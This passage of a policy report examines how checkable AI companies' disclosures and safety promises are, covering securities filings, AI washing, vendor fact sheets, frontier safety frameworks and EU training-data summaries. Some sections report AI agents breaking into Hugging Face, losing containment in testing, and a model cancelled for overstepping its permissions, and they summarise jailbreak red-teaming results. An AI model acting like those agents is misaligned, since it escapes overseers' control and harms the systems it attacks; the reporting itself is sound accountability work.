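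Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, searched 26,279 AI passages in S&P 500 companies' filings for statements that the company uses AI. To pass, a passage had to identify the company or one of its units, an AI technology and a task, and state that the technology was already in use. "We use machine learning to route customer requests" would pass, but a plan to build such a system would not. The share of passages that passed fell from about 26% in 2017–2022 to 13% in 2023–2025.

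Companies gave more concrete information, as the number of passages that passed more than tripled, from about 8 to 25 per 100 filings, but the total number of AI passages grew sixfold. Most of the growth was in passages that Karasan classed as general or uncertain, while the share about plans hardly changed. A detailed warning about a risk would also fail, so not every passage that failed is boilerplate. The language model that classified the passages missed almost half of those about actual use, so Karasan corrected the totals using 1,000 annotated passages.

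### Responsible-AI policies

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, is the largest survey of corporate AI policies, covering 2,972 companies around the world. A language model searched annual reports, responsible-AI web pages and other public documents for answers to a fixed set of questions. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their answers.

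| What the company reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A named governance framework that it follows | 13% |
| A policy that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

One page of the survey gives 28.7% for named frameworks, but the text beside that figure says nearly nine in ten companies do not commit to one. This fits the 13% given elsewhere.

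Companies announce a strategy much more often than they describe the controls behind it. Some may have controls they don't publish, and the survey cannot distinguish them from companies with none. The 43.7% figure also measures completeness, so a company counts as having a strategy even if it is boilerplate.

Only 14% of companies showed that they had policies to limit AI's harm to workers, and those policies were often too general to assess. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO contrast a commitment to protect employees from AI bias, which nobody could evaluate, with a requirement to audit every algorithmic screening tool for bias once a year. An auditor could check whether the company had done each audit, though a completed audit would not prove that the tool was fair. New York City already requires such audits for some hiring tools.

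### AI washing

"AI washing" means making exaggerated or false claims to use AI. Unlike boilerplate, it can be very specific. A false statement that a company uses machine learning to route customer requests would pass Karasan's test, because the test covers only what the company wrote. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* describes companies that keep cautious wording in their annual reports but make bolder claims in investor presentations and videos, which most text-monitoring tools don't cover.

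The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought several cases against companies and their founders. In each of these three, the claim was about who or what did a particular job:

| Company | Claim | Fact that would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (2024) | Its AI used clients' personal data to help choose investments | It had not used the data that way |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company (2025) | Its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People had to step in on most orders |
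| Nate, a shopping app (2025) | AI completed customers' purchases | Contract workers completed them by hand |

Delphia and Presto settled with the SEC, and Delphia paid $225,000. The SEC and federal prosecutors charged Nate's founder with misleading investors, so the last row describes an allegation.

The public could not have checked any of these claims properly, because the evidence was in the companies' systems and staffing records. An auditor or regulator could have checked them by finding out what the software did and how many tasks people completed. If Presto had only called itself "an AI-driven company", the SEC would have had a much harder case. A lawyer might reasonably conclude that vague claims are safer, although a true, up-to-date specific claim would also have avoided the problem.

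### The GovAI Coalition FactSheet

Governments that buy AI products can question vendors directly. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, does this with its AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, data, performance and oversight. Hundreds of vendors have used it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They partnered with the coalition's leaders and attended its meetings.

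Vendors explained the purpose of their products well, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks for this. For training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark. One vendor's whole description was "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which would fit many models. Vendors gave no performance results in 21 forms, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. None of the vendors that gave results had used a public dataset, so a buyer could not repeat the test. A typical claim was "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

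The interviews help explain how vendors produce these answers. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and some vendors treat the form as an advertisement, including one that wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Another answered the question about performance with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which interests a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

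Vendors also worry that competitors will read their answers, either in the registry or through public-records requests. Some can't answer fully because they build on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and don't know what data went into it. A vague answer about training data may therefore come from secrecy or from ignorance, and the buyer can't tell which unless the vendor says so.

Public employees struggle to judge the answers. The coalition mainly reviews forms for completeness and leaves each government to interpret them. Some agencies lack the technical knowledge to do this, and one employee wanted to know only how a product solved the problem, without technical detail. Agencies often rely instead on certificates for general security practices, which don't show how well a model works or whether it is biased.

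The forms were more useful for starting conversations. If a vendor writes that people review the system's output for bias, for example, the agency can ask who they are and what they look for. One agency got more candid answers because the vendor "felt safe in the relationship". Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form this way, alongside audits and trials, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the answers alone. These conversations could give buyers claims they can check, but the public would still see only the vague answers in the registry.

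### The legal defence of general wording

Lawyers recommend broad warnings in annual reports because investors may sue when a company's share price falls, arguing that it failed to warn them. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) explains that legal teams therefore advise listing many generic hazards, partly to use legal protections for forward-looking statements. For example, "AI may harm our business" covers both a chatbot that gives wrong answers and one that leaks customers' data, while a warning about wrong answers covers only the first.

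The SEC requires the risk factors section to cover the important factors that make an investment speculative or risky, so the section isn't meant to explain how a bank's fraud detector works.

Copying makes the texts still more alike. Lee, a lawyer who writes about these disclosures, calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive" and says companies are often influenced by what their peers write. In *The Most Common AI “Risk Factor” Categories*, the law firm Cooley gives companies a ready list of warnings, but tells them to tailor these to their own circumstances. Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, criticised companies for including disclosures just because a competitor has them, and warned of a "disclosure death spiral".

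All this explains much of the hedging about future events, and why so many warnings sound alike. It is a weaker excuse for leaving out facts about the present, such as which AI systems a company relies on and what it has done to control a risk it names. Official UK guidance asks companies to describe risks specific to them, and the SEC amended its rule in 2020 to discourage companies from listing generic risks. General wording can also leave a company legally exposed, because US courts often refuse to treat boilerplate as a meaningful warning. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors pursue a fraud claim against Meta (formerly Facebook) for describing misuse of users' data as something that might happen when it already had.

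Some companies may have nothing more specific to report. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that many boards are still learning to manage AI risks and may lack the information. That would be a reason to keep the disclosure short or to admit that the company hasn't yet assessed the risk.

The legal defence explains even less of the vagueness outside annual reports. Securities law doesn't require companies to publish responsible-AI principles, so a company that fears being held to a promise can leave it out. The vendors in the FactSheet study had a fair commercial reason to hide their methods. But an error rate on a described test would reveal little about how a product works, and some of the vendors published exact figures when those figures helped them sell.

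SEC chair Atkins has suggested moving common risks into a shared list outside annual reports and protecting companies from lawsuits over generic risks they leave out. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) quotes his argument that companies could then focus on risks "more distinctive to their business". These changes would remove a reason for writing boilerplate and make the remaining warnings easier to find. But companies would still have to choose to add specific facts, and they would still fear giving competitors or investors' lawyers something to use.

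## Safety promises and statements about risk

Safety frameworks are mostly promises. Nobody can check whether a company has kept a promise until it is due, and the wording largely determines whether anyone can check it then.

### What a checkable promise contains

A checkable promise has a triggering event, a threshold, a required action, a deadline, and a public sign that the company kept its word.

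xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote a promise like this in August 2025. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty, xAI would not deploy it. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Readers could judge that excuse for themselves, since they knew both the limit and the score.

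OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains one fairly precise promise and one vague one. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Before deploying a model at the lower "High" level, OpenAI will have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm".

| Part | The promise to halt | The promise to minimize risk |
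|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model in development reaches Critical | OpenAI wants to deploy a model that has reached High |
| Threshold | In cybersecurity, for example, the model can exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided | No figure for how much risk may remain |
| Required action | Stop development | Add safeguards that are good enough |
| Deadline | At once | Before deployment |
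| Public sign | None, unless OpenAI announces the halt | The test findings OpenAI publishes with each major release |

Even the promise to halt is open to interpretation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts said the models involved seemed to have reached the Critical threshold. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether they had. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. But he noted that it refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and that the ones used in the attack might not qualify.

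OpenAI first designated a model as Critical on 1 September, in its announcement *Path to Astra*. Its duty to halt development ends once it has specified the safeguards a Critical model needs. After that, the vaguer promise that safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk applies during development too.

Some statements in these documents sound like promises, but nothing the company did could break them. For example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star".

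### Statements about how dangerous a model is

To decide whether it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk, a company has to judge how much risk is left. OpenAI made such a judgement in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It had asked outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. In 1,375 hours, they found six complete and 14 partial jailbreaks, mostly using earlier versions of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests when allowed up to 200 tries per request.

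OpenAI published all these figures and concluded that the risk was sufficiently minimized. Its main reasons were that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that its monitoring would still catch people who used them, and that it could fix jailbreaks quickly. The conclusion may be right, but it is not specific in the way the test results are, because OpenAI did not say how many jailbreaks, or how few hours to find one, would have changed it.

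*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from four developers. The better ones let a reader follow the reasoning from the tested ability to the threshold, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it applied the stronger protections that the threshold required. A reader who can't repeat the tests can still check whether the decision follows from the rule.

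In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and permissions, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). OpenAI did not say what the bar was. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell whether its next model met the same bar or a lower one.

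### How the frameworks score

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in December 2025. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores measure which commitments a company has written down, so a low score doesn't mean the company broke any.

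Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to determine afterwards whether it kept them.

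The criteria come from older industries, including aviation, nuclear power and finance, which have had decades to learn from accidents. AI developers have to plan for abilities that no model has yet shown. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk and linking a model's capabilities to them. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

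They also calculated a fairer target, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion:

| Area | Best practice among the 12 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards and other responses to risk | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |
| Overall | 54% | 18% |

Even the best practice in risk analysis scores only 39%, which is reasonable to excuse because the field is young. Companies need no new science to appoint a senior risk officer or involve their internal auditors, so the same excuse is a poor one for weak governance. The median score for having a risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

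### How companies did on earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks for AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that the companies had met them. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

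Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The 11 companies that had published nothing pulled the average down to 17%. Those companies may still have protected their models well, because only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. For the same reason, OpenAI's score of 83.3% mostly shows that it documented its work.

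The wording of the commitments made them harder to score. One was to "empower" trust and safety teams, with no indication of what would count as doing so. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify what evidence would show that a company had met it, and suggest that companies publish a progress report six months after signing.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of behaviour, including military work and protection for whistleblowers. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B- and OpenAI a C+.

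According to the institute, several companies had published fuller frameworks, but these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. The institute published its evidence, but outsiders can't fully retrace how a company got its grade, because each expert chose how to weight the evidence and the individual grades are confidential.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

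OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. The company announced in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity, and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". It had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI lacked one of the safeguards required by its own Preparedness Framework. Before OpenAI uses a model rated High in cybersecurity at large scale inside the company, the framework requires safeguards "against misalignment", which protect against a model that deceives staff, sabotages research or hides its abilities. California law now requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the group also accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

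OpenAI disagreed about what it had promised. The disputed text is in a table with one column for the risk and another for the required safeguards:

| Column | Relevant wording for High cybersecurity capability |
|---|---|
| Risk | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could get around OpenAI's controls might undermine its handling of every other risk |
| Safeguards | Require safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use (no mention of autonomy) |

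OpenAI had added a note to the full system card saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The note said OpenAI had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

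Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). His reading is the more natural one, because someone who wants to know what OpenAI must do would look in the requirements column, which has no condition about autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some support, though. The safeguards address the danger of a model escaping OpenAI's controls, and the risk column mentions that danger only in combination with autonomy. A second table in the framework requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and has reached High in any category. If High cybersecurity capability were enough by itself to require the safeguards, that rule would add little for cybersecurity, though it would still matter for biology. There was also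 some doubt before the dispute, because *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written when the framework was new, listed misalignment safeguards as the response to High cybersecurity capability but added "probably".

OpenAI's own card nearly proves the breach if the critics' reading is right. OpenAI admitted there that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, which could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for such safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, whether there was a breach depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for that, and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks of autonomous work. Outsiders could largely check the promise from the card on the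 critics' reading, but nobody could check it properly on OpenAI's.

No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegation by early December 2026. In February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in a future version, and by August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

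The Hugging Face attack revived the argument because the models involved had worked unaided for days. Johnston said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. But these models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't establish what that model could do in February.

In November the California attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how well it monitored and contained its models. The suit relies on California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, so the court may not decide what the framework required.

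The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Readers of OpenAI's documents could not have discovered that difference. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major lab has found, and that OpenAI has been transparent about the incident (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

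### Promises that readers can check for themselves

The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September 2026. In May, OpenAI had published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's law. OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign a tier from one to three for each risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the system cards for the next three releases contained no tiers.

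Anyone can check that by reading the cards. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law, and described the new policy as explaining how its existing practices fit the rules. It might also have done the assessment and assigned the tiers without publishing them.

Google left a similar gap in February 2026. In its framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said it ran on. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said its earlier evaluations applied, then added that it had run more. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released with its own model card a week later.

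### Would companies promise less?

Companies may make fewer promises if critics hold them to the exact wording. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

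A company that promises to stop at a threshold usually also measures whether its model has reached it. A stricter promise can therefore make the company's statements about risk less trustworthy, unless someone else does the measuring.

Making promises legally binding may have a similar effect. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

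The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. But it isn't clear that demands for precision caused this. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, blamed competition, saying the company couldn't make commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". A vaguer pledge would have been easier to keep mainly because it would have required less.

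A company can also change a promise and explain why. As Johnston pointed out, California's law lets companies revise their plans but not violate them or lie about them. Anthropic changed its policy openly, and critics could identify exactly what it had dropped because the old commitment was specific. OpenAI included a change log in its 2025 framework and explained that it had moved long-range autonomy to a list of research topics, partly because its understanding of the threat was immature. Ten months later, the lack of a threshold for that ability became central to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

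Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened commitments without clear justification. Without a change log, readers can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. An explanation is also more convincing if it comes before the release it affects, but OpenAI published its interpretation of the disputed safeguard along with the model.

However, explaining a change doesn't replace the protection a company has removed. Gallagher wants outsiders to set minimum standards, as an independent board does for company accounts in the US, so that developers can't escape scrutiny by promising less. These outsiders would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which companies have so far mostly avoided stating.

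## Disclosure duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them, regardless of any voluntary commitments. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) expect developers to meet most of the Act's requirements through internal and confidential documents. The main exception is the training-data summary, which developers must publish under Article 53(1)(d).

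### Who sees what

| Information about a general-purpose model | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| Summary of the content used for training | Everyone |
| Technical documentation, including how the developer trained and tested the model | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| The model's abilities and limits | Companies that build products on the model |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | The developer must have one but need not publish it |
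| Serious incidents involving the most advanced models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, can ask for a developer's test results, but Article 53 of the AI Act does not require the developer to publish them. These results are the claims that outsiders could most easily check, and they remain mainly in confidential documentation unless a company chooses to include them in a system card.

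Companies that build on a model can compare the documentation they receive with how the model behaves. If they think the developer has broken the rules, they can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The AI Office also has a tool for whistleblowers.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products and services. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide or deploy certain systems have had to meet the Act's transparency duties, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For example, people must be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot, and deployers must label deepfakes. These notices show that a company is using AI, but not how well the AI works.

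Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, don't apply yet. They include technical documentation for authorities, instructions for deployers, entries in a public EU database, and human oversight by deployers. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed most of them from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

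### The training-data template

On 24 July 2025, the European Commission published the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, which contains the form that developers must fill in. The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025. Developers must publish it by the day a model goes on the EU market, but they have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before the duty began. The AI Office could enforce the duty only from 2 August 2026. Free and open-source models still need a summary, although they are exempt from some of the AI Act's other documentation duties.

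The template has three sections. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model and gives the general size and character of the training data. In the second, it lists its data sources. In the third, it describes how it respected website owners' refusals to let companies mine their content and how it removed illegal material. The summary must cover every stage of training, including later adjustments to the model's behaviour.

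How much a developer must say depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and the type of media |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
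| Websites it crawled | The names and behaviour of its crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Its users' data | Whether it used any, from which services, and the type of media |
| Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it |

A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically. Small companies can list fewer domains, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower.

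The Commission set these different disclosure requirements to protect trade secrets. It reasons that rightsholders who license their work already know about the deal, and that datasets anyone can download need little secrecy. This approach serves a publisher that signed a licence better than a researcher who wants to trace a model's faults to their source. Developers also don't have to disclose how much of their data came from each source, though Meta disclosed this voluntarily for LLaMA in 2023.

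Developers report the total size of their training data by choosing one of three bands for each type of media. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the middle band spans a factor of 10,000. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, compared the summaries for 11 models shortly before enforcement began. The top band included Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but also SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. The band is a specific claim, but it is so broad that a developer could hardly get it wrong. Open Future, a European policy group, had proposed exact sizes, and complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office watered down much of the detail.

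Maynard found the question about users' data more informative. OpenAI and Meta said they had trained on it, while the developers of three open models said they had not.

Developers must fill in the form accurately and in good faith. The AI Office can check whether they have done so and, if not, fine them up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But it will not check whether a developer used a particular book or song. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders who ask whether they scraped a particular website.

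### How the summaries scored

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the study. They divided the template into small questions and added others about the document itself, such as whether it was easy to find. This gave them 242 metrics in six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade, which measures whether people could act on the information, for example to enforce their copyright.

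An evaluator scores each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight. For example, a question about the list of crawled domains has a weight of 25, while one about the developer's name has a weight of 5. The evaluator averages the results within each dimension and section, leaving out questions that don't apply, and converts the overall averages to letter grades. A second person verified the first five assessments but did not score the summaries independently.

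Blankvoort and colleagues found only those five summaries in January 2026. By early August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, the lab's tracking page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. The lab had graded 64 of them and judged that another 46 models lacked a required summary.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models judged to lack a summary |
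|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ | 0 |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | A+ and B+ | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C (one C+) | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| IBM | 0 | – | – | 4 |

Small developers of open models got the best grades, which makes it hard for a large company to argue that the template is too burdensome. But some of them had less to explain. Bria AI, which makes image models, got a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. It trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little information, so a reader of its summary might still not learn whose pictures it licensed.

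A C grade doesn't mean a developer broke the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues count optional questions as if they were mandatory, to reward companies that go beyond the minimum. The AI Accountability Lab says GPT-5.5's summary follows the template's structure and lost points mainly for general answers where the template encourages more detail.

IBM ranked first on the Stanford transparency index and Writer ranked second, yet the lab found no training-data summary from either. A company can evidently disclose a lot without doing so in the form EU law requires.

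The 46 missing summaries may not all be breaches, because the lab calls its analysis preliminary and some models may share a summary. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, whether it needs its own summary depends on how different its training data was.

Developers seem to have responded more to the threat of fines than to the duty itself. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summaries in March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. The summary for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is dated 2 September, the day before OpenAI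 published the system card. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also graded summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were working to understand the requirements, while Mistral did not reply. The researchers offered to discuss their findings with the four developers that had published clearly labelled summaries. Only the team behind Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative's model, had replied by the time they wrote the paper. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary. That summary, for Apertus v1.5, got a slightly lower transparency grade than the first.

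### Missing details that block checking

In its August review, the AI Accountability Lab described several gaps that leave a reader with nothing to test:

| What the lab found | What a reader cannot find out |
|---|---|
| Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used | Which pages were available for training |
| No developer listed the domains it had crawled | Whether a particular website was a major source |
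| Some developers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers | Which visits to a website came from that developer |
| Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content | Whether it used that method on this model |
| Anthropic gave an end date for the collection of "some data" | When it collected the rest |

Common Crawl periodically releases a new version of its archive. If a developer names the version it used, a newspaper can check whether that version contains its articles, although the developer may have filtered some of them out. If the developer names only Common Crawl, its statement may be true, but the newspaper doesn't know which version to search.

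Writing "may" instead of "did" is worse, because no evidence could contradict the claim. If investigators found that Microsoft had never used the filter on a particular model, "may use" would still be accurate. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model, a form resembling the template, contains an even less informative answer. Where the form asked about public data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Any company could write that, and it doesn't answer the question. The document got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness.

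Enforcement could fix only some of these gaps. The template explicitly requires the names of crawlers and a list of domains, or information on how to get the list. For a public dataset, though, it requires only a name and a link, and a developer could argue that "Common Crawl" meets the naming requirement. The Commission would have to clarify the template to rule that out. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of the domain list.

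It can also be hard to tell which model a summary describes. The lab criticises Google for covering whole families of models in one document despite significant differences between them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies its statements about the types and quantities of data to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which makes them forecasts for any release that OpenAI hasn't trained yet. The Commission lets developers reuse a summary for several versions only if the content would be identical, and it requires updates when further training changes the answers.

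Readers have to find a summary before they can check it. The lab came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident, and OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act. There is no official register. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office host all the summaries on one website.

### Whether outsiders can judge correctness

Blankvoort and colleagues define correctness as information that is "accurate, validated, and reliable". Assessing many of their metrics for correctness requires inside knowledge. One metric is "Were all crawlers which are listed indeed used?" Others concern whether the developer gave the right amount of data, or answered truthfully about using its customers' conversations. The researchers worked from published documents, which aren't enough to answer such questions.

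The evaluators nevertheless gave four of the first five summaries 100% for correctness in the section on users' data. The lab later gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary 86.63% for correctness overall. These scores probably mean only that the evaluators saw nothing wrong, not that they found the answers to be true. Since correctness is part of the transparency grade, a developer that lied consistently could get a good grade.

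Outsiders can judge some of the metrics, such as whether a date is in the right format or an answer is in the right field. Hugging Face scored 42% for correctness on synthetic data in its SmolLM3 summary, where it left out one field and put the information in the next. This error of form is little evidence of whether Hugging Face described its data truthfully.

The template allows a few claims that the public could show to be false. Suppose a developer names its crawler and says that it obeys robots.txt, a file in which website owners state which pages crawlers may visit. If an owner's server records show that the crawler visited forbidden pages, the owner has evidence against the claim. The records wouldn't show whether the developer then trained on those pages, and the owner can't make this check if the developer doesn't name the crawler.

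Most other answers can be checked only by the AI Office, which can demand documents, or by an employee willing to contact it. Maynard points out that nobody outside the companies has confirmed any of the yes-or-no answers in the summaries, so although many are checkable by a regulator, none is yet verified.

### The first information requests

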